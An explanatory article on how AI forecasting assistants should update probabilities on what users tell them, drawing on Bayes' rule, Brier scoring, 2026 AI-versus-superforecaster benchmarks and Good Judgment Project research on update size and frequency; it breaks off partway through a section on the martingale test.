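# How AI Forecasting Assistants Should Update on Information Users Supply

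## Forecasts, scores and what users tell a forecasting assistant

A forecasting assistant is an AI system that gives a user probabilities for future events and can revise them in conversation. Most run on general language models such as ChatGPT or Claude, often with extra software that has the model do research before it gives a probability.

Suppose a firm's main competitor has agreed to merge with another company, and a user at the firm asks a forecasting assistant whether the merger will close by 30 June. The assistant searches the news and puts the chance at 30%. The user then replies with something new. Any change the assistant now makes to its forecast is an update, and the size of the update is the absolute change in percentage points, so a move from 30% to 45% is an update of 15 points. How large the update should be depends a good deal on what kind of thing the user sent.

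- The user may state a fact, for instance that the antitrust regulator has asked both companies for more documents. A user claim like this can be false, or true and already part of the 30%, so the assistant has to judge how reliable it is as well as what it would imply.
- The user may paste in a document, such as the regulator's letter. The assistant can then read the evidence for itself and need not rely on the user's account, though it still has to work out where the document came from and which lines in it are news.
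- The user may give a probability, say 60%. This user estimate is worth as much as the knowledge and skill behind it, and the assistant can see neither.
- The user may offer an argument, perhaps that both boards lose money with every month of delay and will therefore hurry. An argument need not contain any new fact, so it should move the forecast only if it exposes something the assistant missed or weighed badly.
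- The user may express a wish, most likely that the deal falls through. Hope is not evidence about what regulators or lenders will do, and it should move the forecast by nothing.

Real messages mix probabilities, factual claims and wishes. For example, a user might write that the firm's lawyer says 60% because the regulator's staff have finished their review. The 60% rests partly on the finished review, so an assistant that updates on both separately counts the same evidence twice. A wish can also come with a fact. If the firm hopes the merger fails and is about to file an objection with the regulator, only the filing is evidence.

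### What a probability commits the forecaster to

If an assistant gives a merger a 30% chance of closing on time and it does, the forecast may have been wrong, or this may have been one of the roughly three in ten events that happen when the forecast is 30%. One outcome can't show which, so forecasts have to be judged over many events. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

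A forecaster can be calibrated without indicating which events to expect. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who says 50% for every event is perfectly calibrated. Another says 80% for five of them, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. The second forecaster is also calibrated, and is more useful because the forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

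The event also needs a precise description. Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports three forecasts of the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. A system from the company FutureSearch gave 7%, and one from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, meaning someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments, gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. Some apparent disagreements between a user and an assistant will come from ambiguities like this. If the user counts the merger as done when the regulator approves it, and the assistant waits for the legal closing, they can give very different numbers even if they agree about what is likely to happen.

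### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory has an exact rule for updates. The probability before a piece of information is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule is simplest when one writes the probabilities as odds, the chance for against the chance against:

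posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one in ten parts from a machine is faulty. A sensor sounds an alarm for 60% of the faulty parts and for 10% of the good ones, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 6. Before the alarm, the odds that a part is faulty are 1 to 9. Afterwards they are 6 to 9, which is a probability of 6/15, or 40%.

If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also sounds, the odds go from 6 to 9 up to 36 to 9, and the probability from 40% to 80%. The first alarm raised the probability by 30 points and the second by 40, although they were equally strong evidence. Had the prior been 90%, one alarm would have added only about 8 points. So you can't tell how strong the forecaster took the evidence to be from the size of the update in points alone. If the second alarm only repeats the first sensor's signal, its likelihood ratio, given what is already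 known, is 1, and it should not change the forecast.

The rule covers everything a user might send. Someone who wants the merger to fail would want that whether or not it was going to fail, so the wish has a likelihood ratio of 1. A news story that the assistant has already counted also has a ratio of 1. A new fact about the regulator has some other ratio, and once the assistant estimates it, the same multiplication turns 30% into a new figure. Estimating the ratio is the hard part, because the assistant has no table of how often regulators ask for documents in deals that go on to close late.

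### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the merger closes on time, the assistant's 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it does not, the forecast scores 0.09. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

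Squaring gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. If the evidence supports a probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the score to expect is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term comes from chance in the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Suppose the evidence about the merger supports 30%, and the user persuades the assistant to forecast 60% without supplying any evidence. The expected score rises by 0.09, from 0.21 to 0.30.

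Brier scores from different studies can be compared directly only if they use the same scale. The more common version runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original version, which some researchers still use, runs from 0 to 2. It adds up the squared errors for the event and for its absence, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 on the shorter scale and 0.5 on the longer one, so a score of 0.30 is worse than that forecast on the shorter scale and much better than it on the longer one. The quickest way to identify a study's scale is to find what a constant 50% forecast would score.

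### How accurate AI forecasters are in late 2026

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on tournament questions. Two sets of comparisons support this, and they have different weaknesses.

ForecastBench is a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. As Epoch AI points out, its questions are about events whose outcomes are still unknown, so the answers can't have been in any model's training data. It compares models with a group of superforecasters, a name originally given to the top 2% of forecasters in each season of the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, still ranked the superforecasters first after the benchmark opened to outside teams. By July 2026 their lead had more or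 less disappeared. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind all scored too close to the superforecasters for a statistical test to separate them. If a system and the superforecasters were really equally accurate, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one would be 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. Researchers usually want a probability below 0.05 before they call a gap real.

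Software generates half the benchmark's questions from data series such as share prices. The merger question seems more like those in the other half, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Cassi's system outranked the median superforecaster on those questions too. But entrants see the market's price on them, and Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found no entrant that demonstrably beat that price.

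The institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024. Its comparison extrapolates from them, and it concedes that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the humans worked mostly alone and hardly revised their forecasts, whereas discussion and revision are a large part of how superforecasters normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, but its objection is fair.

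The second set of comparisons uses new human forecasters every season. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament series called FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus hides the professionals' answers so that the bots can't copy them. It picks the ten best bots by their results on the questions the professionals don't answer, pools each team's forecasts (by taking the median, on yes-or-no questions) and scores the two teams head to head. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest result along with the earlier ones.

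| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The summer lead of 0.26 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), but that does not prove the teams are equal. In the spring, with 99 shared questions, the plausible range ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. On that season's yes-or-no questions, like the merger, the bots trailed by 2.51 points. The professionals won 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, they often did so by larger margins.

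Parity does not extend to every AI forecaster either. Wilson found that a team of all 274 summer bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The firm in the example may well be using an ordinary chat assistant. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general models about six months behind the specialised systems, though this is an informed impression, not a measurement.

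The Metaculus synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026* gives firmer evidence on the comparison with ordinary users. In the platform's spring 2026 cup, a simple bot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news feed and a standard prompt, would have placed 33rd among 1,130 humans. It would have ranked that high partly because most entrants skipped many questions. Against the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of them, 33rd is a little below the middle. But those 54 are committed hobbyists and experts, who forecast more often and more carefully than most people who ask an assistant about a merger.

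### Why the assistant's accuracy changes what a user's words are worth

Deference is the weight a forecast gives to what the user says, and the right amount depends on what the user and the assistant are each better at. If both have read the same press coverage of the merger, the user's 60% is mostly a second reading of evidence that the assistant has already weighed. That second reading was worth a lot when people read such evidence better than machines did. The median public forecaster once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters, but had dropped to 22nd by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. As the assistant improves, it makes fewer errors that a typical user's bare opinion could correct.

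A fact does not lose value in this way, because a better forecaster needs it just as much as a worse one. If the regulator's letter is in the user's inbox and nowhere on the internet, it is private information, meaning relevant information that the user has and the assistant lacks. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which taking away an AI forecaster's search tools made its Brier score 3.6 times worse. That figure covers the loss of all recent news at once, so it does not measure the value of any single fact, but it does show that the model's reasoning could do little to replace missing information.

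Users will often be wrong about which of their facts are private. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes an agent from Preseen, a company he works with, that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. A system like that would probably have found a trade-press story about the merger. But de Neufville also notes that these agents cannot open some web pages that people can, are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. Users can get around the first problem by pasting in the document, and can correct the other two with a good argument.

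Some opinions deserve more weight than the general rule suggests. A lawyer on the deal may know something she cannot disclose, and her 60% is then the only evidence of it the assistant will get. Opinions also deserve more weight on subjects where AI forecasters have a poor record. Alexander's example is AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within the year. He counts this among their underestimates.

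Another reason to be cautious about the leaderboards is that they score what a system concludes from its own research, with no user in the conversation. An assistant that hears about the regulator's request has to estimate how likely the merger is to close on time, given that the request is real. This is a conditional forecast. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but still placed the systems below top superforecasters. An assistant can therefore give a trustworthy first forecast of 30% and still update badly on the user's reply.

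## How large and how frequent good forecasters' updates are

An assistant can revise its forecast too little, making poor use of what the user told it, or too much, letting a minor detail outweigh everything it knew before. Psychologists have documented both mistakes in people. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards argued that people who receive new evidence revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. Later work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested that people can also revise too far, because they give too much weight to whatever is recent or memorable. So it isn't obvious whether skilled forecasters make large updates or small ones.

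In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied records from the Good Judgment Project and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. The study's other results, however, count against advising an AI to update in small steps.

### The data and the measures

The project's tournament ran for four seasons between 2011 and 2015, and most of its questions were geopolitical. *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov's article in Scientific American, gives two examples: whether Angela Merkel would win Germany's 2013 election, and whether China would have a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012. A typical question stayed open for about three months, and participants could revise their forecasts whenever they liked. The main analysis covers 481 questions and 515 people who had each updated their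 forecasts on at least ten questions. They worked alone and couldn't see anyone else's forecasts.

Each forecast stood until the forecaster replaced it, and was scored for each day it stood. The researchers used the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Because people chose their own questions, which varied in difficulty, the researchers also compared each score with other people's scores on the same question.

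They measured three habits:

- Frequency is the number of different forecasts a person gives on a question, counting the first one.
- Magnitude is the average size of the person's updates in percentage points.
- Confirmation is the share of the person's forecasts that merely re-enter the current figure.

Suppose a forecaster enters 25%, then 25% again, then 45%, and finally 9%. One of the four entries, the repeated 25%, is a confirmation. It doesn't count toward frequency, so the frequency is 3. The two updates are 20 and 36 points, so the magnitude is their average, 28 points.

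The researchers split each person's questions at random into two halves, then used how often and how much the person updated on one half to predict their accuracy on the other. They repeated this with 50 different splits. Using the same questions for both measures would have built in a link between them, since someone who starts badly wrong on a question has further to move and also gets a bad score. Both updating habits were very stable, with a correlation between halves of 0.98 for frequency and 0.79 for magnitude, where 1 would be a perfect match. Splitting the questions removes the effect of one unlucky start, but not the effect of starting badly on most questions.

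### What the accurate forecasters did

The average participant gave 2.0 forecasts per question (a first forecast and one update), and the average update was 20 points. About a fifth of all forecasts were confirmations. The 175 superforecasters, analysed separately, gave 5.1 forecasts per question, with an average update of 11 points. The two groups are not fully comparable, because the superforecasters had all received training and worked in teams of 12 to 15. But superforecasters who made smaller updates were also more accurate than other superforecasters, and the link was about as strong as in the main group.

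Within the main group, people who made larger updates tended to be less accurate. The correlation between magnitude on one half of the questions and Brier scores on the other half was 0.45. People who updated more often tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.32 between frequency and Brier scores. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) had already reported the link with frequency, using data on 743 participants and 199 events from the tournament's first two years.

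Confirmation by itself had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04), but this hid a small disadvantage, because people who confirmed a lot also tended to update a lot. Among people whose updates had the same frequency and magnitude, those who confirmed more scored slightly worse.

The researchers' statistical model predicts a score of 0.36 for an untrained participant with average habits. The same person would score 0.33 with an average update of 10 points and 0.39 with an average update of 31 points. Going from 1.1 to 2.8 forecasts per question also lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.33.

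The researchers also divided people into four types by whether they were above or below the median in update size (19 points) and in forecasts per question (1.6).

| Updates | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
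| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. The Brier score, where lower is better, equals calibration error minus discrimination, plus a constant 0.583 that reflects how unpredictable the outcomes were. People who made small, frequent updates had Brier scores 0.140 better than those who made large, infrequent ones, and 0.119 of that difference came from discrimination. This suggests they were much better at telling which events would happen, and not just more cautious people whose percentages matched the frequencies.

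### Why small updates and frequent updates went with accuracy

Small updates and frequent updates were both associated with accuracy, but for different reasons. To find these reasons, the researchers separately scored each person's first and last forecasts on each question.

The size of people's updates mainly predicted how good their first forecasts were. People whose updates were one standard deviation (about 10 points) larger than average had first forecasts that were 0.12 worse on the researchers' standardised scale, but last forecasts that were only 0.04 worse. In the final third of the time a question was open, update size was unrelated to accuracy. The natural explanation is that people who begin near the right answer have little to correct, have some sense of this, and leave their forecasts roughly where they are.

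How often forecasters updated was unrelated to the quality of their first forecasts, but it was the best predictor of the quality of their last ones. Updating one standard deviation more often was associated with a final score 0.18 better. Timing may explain some of this, since people who keep updating tend to make their last forecast closer to the event, when the outcome is easier to predict. But frequent updaters still did better when the researchers adjusted for the timing of each forecast.

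Frequent updaters and small updaters were also different kinds of people. Frequent updaters logged in more, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness. Small updaters were no higher than others on these measures, but they did better on tests of reasoning. In his Scientific American article, Atanasov compares frequent updaters to Aesop's tortoise and small updaters to the hare, and says the best forecasters combined the strengths of both.

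Later work on the same 515 people supports the idea that small updates are mostly a sign of good first forecasts. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) measured how far each person's first forecasts were from the crowd's consensus at the time. They then fitted a model that drops any predictor that adds too little, running it twice so that each half of the questions supplied the predictors once. Distance from the consensus was the strongest predictor of inaccuracy that didn't require knowing any outcomes. Its weights were 0.137 and 0.098 in the two runs, while those for update size were only 0.004 and 0.040. The weight on update frequency hardly changed between runs. So the size of someone's updates adds little to a prediction of their accuracy once the quality of their first forecasts is known, but how often they update still helps.

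### The training experiment

These findings are correlational, but the project also ran an experiment in which it randomly assigned about half of each season's participants to an hour of training. The training taught them to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened in the past), average conflicting sources, and revise when new information arrived. Although it never told them to make smaller updates, their updates averaged 19 points, compared with 22 for untrained participants, a 12% reduction. They also updated about 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075). Training improved accuracy by roughly 8 to 10% in each season.

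The researchers then estimated how much of the improvement came from each habit. They attributed 29% to smaller updates, with a plausible range from 9% to 55%, and 17% to more frequent updates, with a range that just includes zero.

The 29% figure is the best evidence that small updates themselves help, and Atanasov and colleagues describe it as a causal effect. But the experiment randomised the training, not the size of the updates, so the estimate can't rule out that learning about base rates improved people's first forecasts. They would then have had less to correct, and would have made smaller updates and scored better without the smaller updates causing the better scores.

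Base rates could also shrink updates by giving people something stable to weigh the news against. The researchers illustrate this with two models that FiveThirtyEight published for the 2016 US presidential election. One used only polls, while the other also used steadier information, such as economic indicators, and moved less from day to day. Forecasters who actually have more background knowledge about a question will also, rightly, move less on each new item.

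### Would smaller updates have helped?

Atanasov and colleagues used a simulation to test whether small updates are good in themselves. If so, shrinking everyone's updates should have improved their scores. They took each person's actual forecasts on a question, multiplied every update by the same factor, from 0.7 to 1.3, and scored the resulting last forecast. With updates 30% smaller, the forecaster who went from 25% to 45% to 9% would have gone from 25% to 39% to about 14%. With updates 30% larger, the same forecaster would have gone from 25% to 51% to about 4%.

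Shrinking the updates worsened scores by up to 4%, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% improved scores by only 0.3%. Even people who made small updates would have improved their scores by 0.7% with larger ones. Individually, 65% of participants would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. No change in update size that the researchers tried would have helped the remaining 10%.

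People therefore underreacted slightly, but correcting this would have barely improved accuracy. Choosing forecasters who made small updates would have improved it far more. Their average score was 0.22, compared with 0.29 for those who made large updates (lower is better).

The simulation is limited because it scales all of a person's updates by the same factor. If people overreact to trivial news and underreact to important news, the two errors partly offset each other, and the best single factor will be close to 1 even though many of the updates were the wrong size.

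### How people can underreact and still move too much

Another test in the same study seems to contradict the simulation. The test comes from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), which proves that the forecasts of someone who follows Bayes' rule can, on average, move only as much as the uncertainty in the first forecast allows. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, including the final jump to the outcome. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 of the tournament's forecasters and found 20% more movement than Bayes' rule allows. Atanasov and colleagues also found excess movement, nearly all of it among people who made large updates. People who made small updates came close to what Bayes' rule requires.

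People can move too much and still benefit from larger updates, because the two tests measure different things. In the simulation, multiplying every update by 1.2 affects the score only by moving the last forecast 20% further from the first. The simulation therefore tests only whether people ended far enough from where they began. The movement test also counts movements that people later reversed.

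Forecasters who partly forget what they knew before, which Augenblick and Rabin call base-rate neglect, can fail both tests. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and receives four independent reports: one favourable, one unfavourable, then two more favourable. Each favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the unfavourable one has a ratio of 1/3. Bayes' rule gives forecasts of 75%, 50%, 75% and 90%. A forecaster who weighs each report correctly but first shrinks the existing odds to their square root, so that odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, goes to 75%, 37%, 70% and 82%. These forecasts move a total of nearly 110 points, compared with 90 under Bayes' rule, and still end below the correct 90%. If each update had been 20% larger, the last forecast would have been closer, at about 88%, but the swings would have been even wider.

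An overconfident first forecast can have the same effect. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of a set of events, 30% of which then happen, and never updates. Under Bayes' rule, the squared movement from a 10% forecast should average 0.09, but the squared jumps from this person's forecasts to the outcomes average 0.25. By this measure the person is far too volatile, despite never changing a forecast. The jump to the outcome also affects real forecasters' scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that if two people make updates of the same size, the one whose last forecasts are less accurate gets the higher volatility score.

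The data don't show how much each of these mechanisms contributed. A rule about the size of updates wouldn't fix the cause in either case. The forgetful forecaster needs to keep taking earlier evidence into account, and the overconfident one needs a better first forecast. An assistant in a long conversation could make the forgetful forecaster's mistake if it took each new message seriously but lost track of the evidence that supported its original 30%.

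### The argument for capping updates

The case for making an AI update in small steps can be put like this:

1. The most accurate human forecasters make small updates.
2. Making small updates is part of what makes them accurate.
3. An AI that adopted the habit would become more accurate in the same way.
4. What a user tells an assistant is similar to the news that those forecasters were following.
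5. So an assistant should keep its updates small, for instance by never moving more than 10 points on one message.

The starting point is true only of averages. An average update of 11 points can come from many updates of 3 points and an occasional one of 60. *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, a summary of advice drawn from the same research, says that the best forecasters often move from 40% to 35% or from 60% to 65%, but that they "also know how to jump".

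The argument first fails when it infers that making small updates leads to accuracy. People who make small updates tend to have had good first forecasts, so they have less to correct. In the simulation, shrinking the updates made the forecasts worse. Atanasov and colleagues warn against reading their results as advice to make small updates, and Atanasov and Himmelstein describe such findings as more useful to people who select forecasters than to forecasters who want to improve. Small revisions are not reliably good in other settings either. In a 2009 study that Atanasov and colleagues cite, experts adjusted a statistical model's forecasts, and their small adjustments made the forecasts worse while their large ones improved them.

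If small updates don't make people accurate, an AI gains nothing by keeping its own updates small. An AI with excellent first forecasts will usually need only small updates, but capping the size of its updates doesn't improve its first forecasts. A cap changes a forecast only when the assistant has judged that the evidence calls for a larger update than the cap allows.

The comparison between user messages and tournament news also fails because most tournament questions moved slowly. Timing mattered to the outcome of 92% of the questions, typically because they asked whether something would happen by a certain date. Where there was a clear status quo, it held 77% of the time. On such questions, one should expect long runs of small updates in one direction. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) explains why this is consistent with Bayes' rule. The rule requires that today's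 forecast equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, and a very likely small fall can balance a very unlikely large rise.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a regulator will sue to block the merger in the next ten weeks, and that the risk is the same every week. The chance of a lawsuit in any one week is then about 3.5%. If the first week is quiet, the forecast should fall to about 27.5%. If the regulator sues, it should go to 100%. A rule against moving more than 10 points would do no harm in the first quiet weeks, and anyone who checked it then would find that it worked well. But it would prevent the move to 100% in the week the regulator sued, when the forecast mattered most.

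The study has some direct evidence that the link depends on the kind of question. On questions where timing mattered and the status quo survived, update magnitude clearly predicted accuracy, with a coefficient of 0.087. On the other questions the coefficient was 0.028, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only 165 people answered enough of those questions to be counted, so the estimate is rough. The researchers also say that their results may not carry over to fields where information arrives in a few decisive pieces, such as clinical trials and professional sports.

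A user's private information often justifies a large update. Suppose the merger needs only one more approval, and the user pastes in a genuine letter that grants it. If such a letter is 20 times as likely when the deal will close on time as when it won't, the odds go from 3 to 7 (30%) up to 60 to 7 (about 90%). An assistant that can move its forecast by at most 10 points would say 40%. Its expected Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better, would be 0.34 instead of 0.09. The cap would lose most of the accuracy that the letter could have added.

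A cap in percentage points also restricts equally strong evidence more at some probabilities than at others. At 50%, a 10-point cap limits the update from any evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1.5. At 1%, the same cap allows a move to 11%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 12. And if the cap applies to each message, a user can move the forecast by up to 30 points by sending three facts separately, but by only 10 by sending them together.

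Some assistants may overreact to what users say, and a cap on the size of their updates could protect against that. Developers could check whether their assistant overreacts by rescaling its past updates, as Atanasov and colleagues did with people's, rather than assume the answer. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compares how much six small open models changed their forecasts when given a relevant news item with how much the Metaculus community changed its forecast. The models changed theirs too little, so a cap would have made them worse. This result may not apply to current systems, because the models were far weaker than the assistants of late 2026 and the community's change is only a stand-in for the right one.

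### What carries over to an assistant

The lesson about first forecasts does carry over. The surest way for an assistant to make small updates for the right reason is to do its research before it gives the first probability. When a large update does happen, it helps to ask whether the assistant could have found the information earlier. If a user moves the merger forecast by 25 points by mentioning a court ruling that was widely reported last month, the first forecast was poor. But if the user shares a letter that nobody outside the firm has seen, the assistant should make a large update, and the first forecast was not at fault.

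Frequent updates help an assistant only when there is new information to update on. The average tournament participant returned to a question once, so they would often have found real news on another visit. The superforecasters made about five forecasts per question, and among them the link between update frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker and no longer statistically significant. In a conversation, messages can arrive every few seconds without containing any news, so five messages that repeat the same rumour about the merger justify at most one update.

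More material does not necessarily provide more information. When Yuan and colleagues gave three of their models the whole series of news items on a question instead of only the latest, the models did not improve. The largest matched the direction of the crowd's movement (up, down or no change) 34% of the time with one item and 30% with the full series. In a version of the test that asked only for the direction, a mid-sized model wrongly answered "up" in cases where the crowd had not moved 221 times with one item and 278 times with the full series. An assistant that reads a long conversation faces a similar risk if it treats each item as a separate reason to change its forecast.

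Tournament participants who often confirmed their forecasts by re-entering the same number did slightly worse. A participant who confirms a forecast after a month may have missed relevant news in that time. This problem doesn't arise when an assistant repeats a 30% forecast ten seconds later in reply to a message with no new evidence, so the finding doesn't imply that assistants should avoid repeating themselves.

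The passage of time can be evidence even when no one sends a message. If the merger still needs approval when the user comes back three weeks later to ask whether it will close by 30 June, the assistant should normally give a lower figure than before, because there is less time left for the approval to arrive. It can do this only if it checks the date and looks for news again before it answers.

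## How to score an update

Suppose the assistant raises its probability that the merger will close from 30% to 90% after reading the regulator's letter, but then a lender unexpectedly pulls out and the merger fails. The update was still good. Another assistant might misread the same letter, drop to 5%, and look more accurate. Whether an update is good depends on the evidence the forecaster had at the time, but an evaluator usually sees only the forecasts and the outcomes.

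*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks the forecasts of AI agents as they do research. One agent had to forecast whether a price would reach $188 in a particular week. It found a report of a daily high of $189.33 and forecast 98%. It then learned that only prices after the question's market opened would count, and when the market opened, so it lowered its forecast in three steps to 45%. The revision made sense because the reported high no longer settled the question. If the price had reached $188 again later that week, the revision would have been just as sensible, but it would have worsened the agent's Brier score from almost 0 to 0.30.

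As with single forecasts, luck tends to average out over many updates. Four measures are useful for scoring sets of updates, and each can miss errors that another would catch.

### The change in Brier score

The most direct measure is how much the update improved the score:

gain = (prior − outcome)² − (posterior − outcome)²

If the assistant moves from 30% to 45% and the merger closes on time, the gain is 0.49 − 0.3025 = 0.1875. If it doesn't, the gain is 0.09 − 0.2025 = −0.1125.

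*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market scoring rule, which could pay forecasters for this gain. Anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. Once the outcome is known, they receive the new forecast's score and pay the old forecast's score, so they earn nothing if they left the forecast unchanged. If the market uses the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, the payment is proportional to the gain. Someone who disagrees with the current forecast expects to earn the most by entering the probability they believe.

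The total of Hanson's payments depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many times the forecast changes in between. So an evaluator can split the gain from a long conversation among the user's messages, and an assistant can't increase its total by breaking one update into several. The split depends on the order of the messages, though. In the earlier example of the faulty part, two equally good alarms raised the probability from 10% to 40% and then to 80%. If the part is faulty, the gain is 0.45 for the first alarm and only 0.32 for the second.

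The gain is very noisy for small updates. If the evidence supports 45%, an update from 30% to 45% is exactly right and has an expected gain of 0.0225, but it still worsens the score 55% of the time. It would take about 180 independent updates like this for the expected average gain to be twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average). For correct updates from 30% to 90%, it would take only four.

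A positive average gain also doesn't show that the updates were the right size. An update improves the expected score whenever it ends closer to the supported probability than it began. If the forecast starts at 30% and the evidence supports 45%, moving to any probability between 30% and 60% is an improvement, so an assistant could consistently move almost twice as far as it should and still show a gain.

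Finally, an assistant can earn a large gain by starting with a bad forecast. If it does no research, opens at 80%, and drops to 30% when the user mentions last month's court ruling, it will probably gain more than an assistant that found the ruling itself. Hanson's market doesn't have this problem, because whoever entered the 80% takes the loss from it. Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting the final Brier score next to the gain.

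### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's movement test doesn't require anyone to know what the evidence supported. It compares two quantities:

movement = the sum of (new forecast − old forecast)² over all updates

uncertainty = forecast × (1 − forecast)

Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for anyone who follows Bayes' rule with a correct prior, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the kind of evidence.

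Take the forecaster from the last section who went from 25% to 45% to 9%, and suppose the event then doesn't happen.

| Step | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 45% | 0.0400 | −0.0600 |
| 45% to 9% | 0.1296 | 0.1656 |
| 9% to 0% | 0.0081 | 0.0819 |
| Total | 0.1777 | 0.1875 |

The forecasts moved about 5% less than expected, which is unremarkable. If the event had happened, the last step would have been from 9% to 100%, and total movement would have been 0.998, more than five times the reduction in uncertainty. A single question is therefore very weak evidence of whether a forecaster updates correctly. Even for a forecaster who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin can reject the hypothesis that the forecaster follows Bayes' rule from one question, at the usual 5% level, only if movement exceeds about 2.07, or eight times the initial uncertainty. They recommend using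 the test on sets of forecasts with a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 17 questions like the one in the table.

The proof is short. For any one step, movement minus reduction in uncertainty works out as

(2 × old forecast − 1) × (old forecast − new forecast)

The forecaster already knows the first bracket, and under Bayes' rule the second averages zero, so the product does too. When an update starts at 50%, the first bracket is zero, so the test can't detect any error in that update. An assistant could go from 50% to 75% every time a user said anything, and the test wouldn't detect the error unless the evaluator also included what happened next.

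Random variation is a bigger problem for language models, which can give different answers to the same prompt. The test counts this variation as movement. Augenblick and Rabin show that random error adds, on average, twice its variance to each step. Suppose an assistant gives ten forecasts on a question that starts at 30%, and its forecasts vary around the right figure with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The noise raises the expected movement from 0.21 to about 0.26, so an assistant that weighs evidence perfectly would seem to move 24% too much. Evaluators can measure the noise by running each prompt several times, then subtract it. But Augenblick and Rabin point out that large random swings in a person's beliefs are arguably a failing in their own right, and a user who asks an assistant only once gets a forecast that includes the noise.

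Opposite errors can also cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. An assistant that did the same could move too far on a rumour and not far enough on a court ruling but still be about right on average, so it is safer to test weak and strong evidence separately.

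### The martingale test

If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, nothing they already know should predict the average change in their next forecast. A sequence with this property is a martingale. The easiest thing to check is the prior itself, with a regression:

update = *a* + *M* × prior + error

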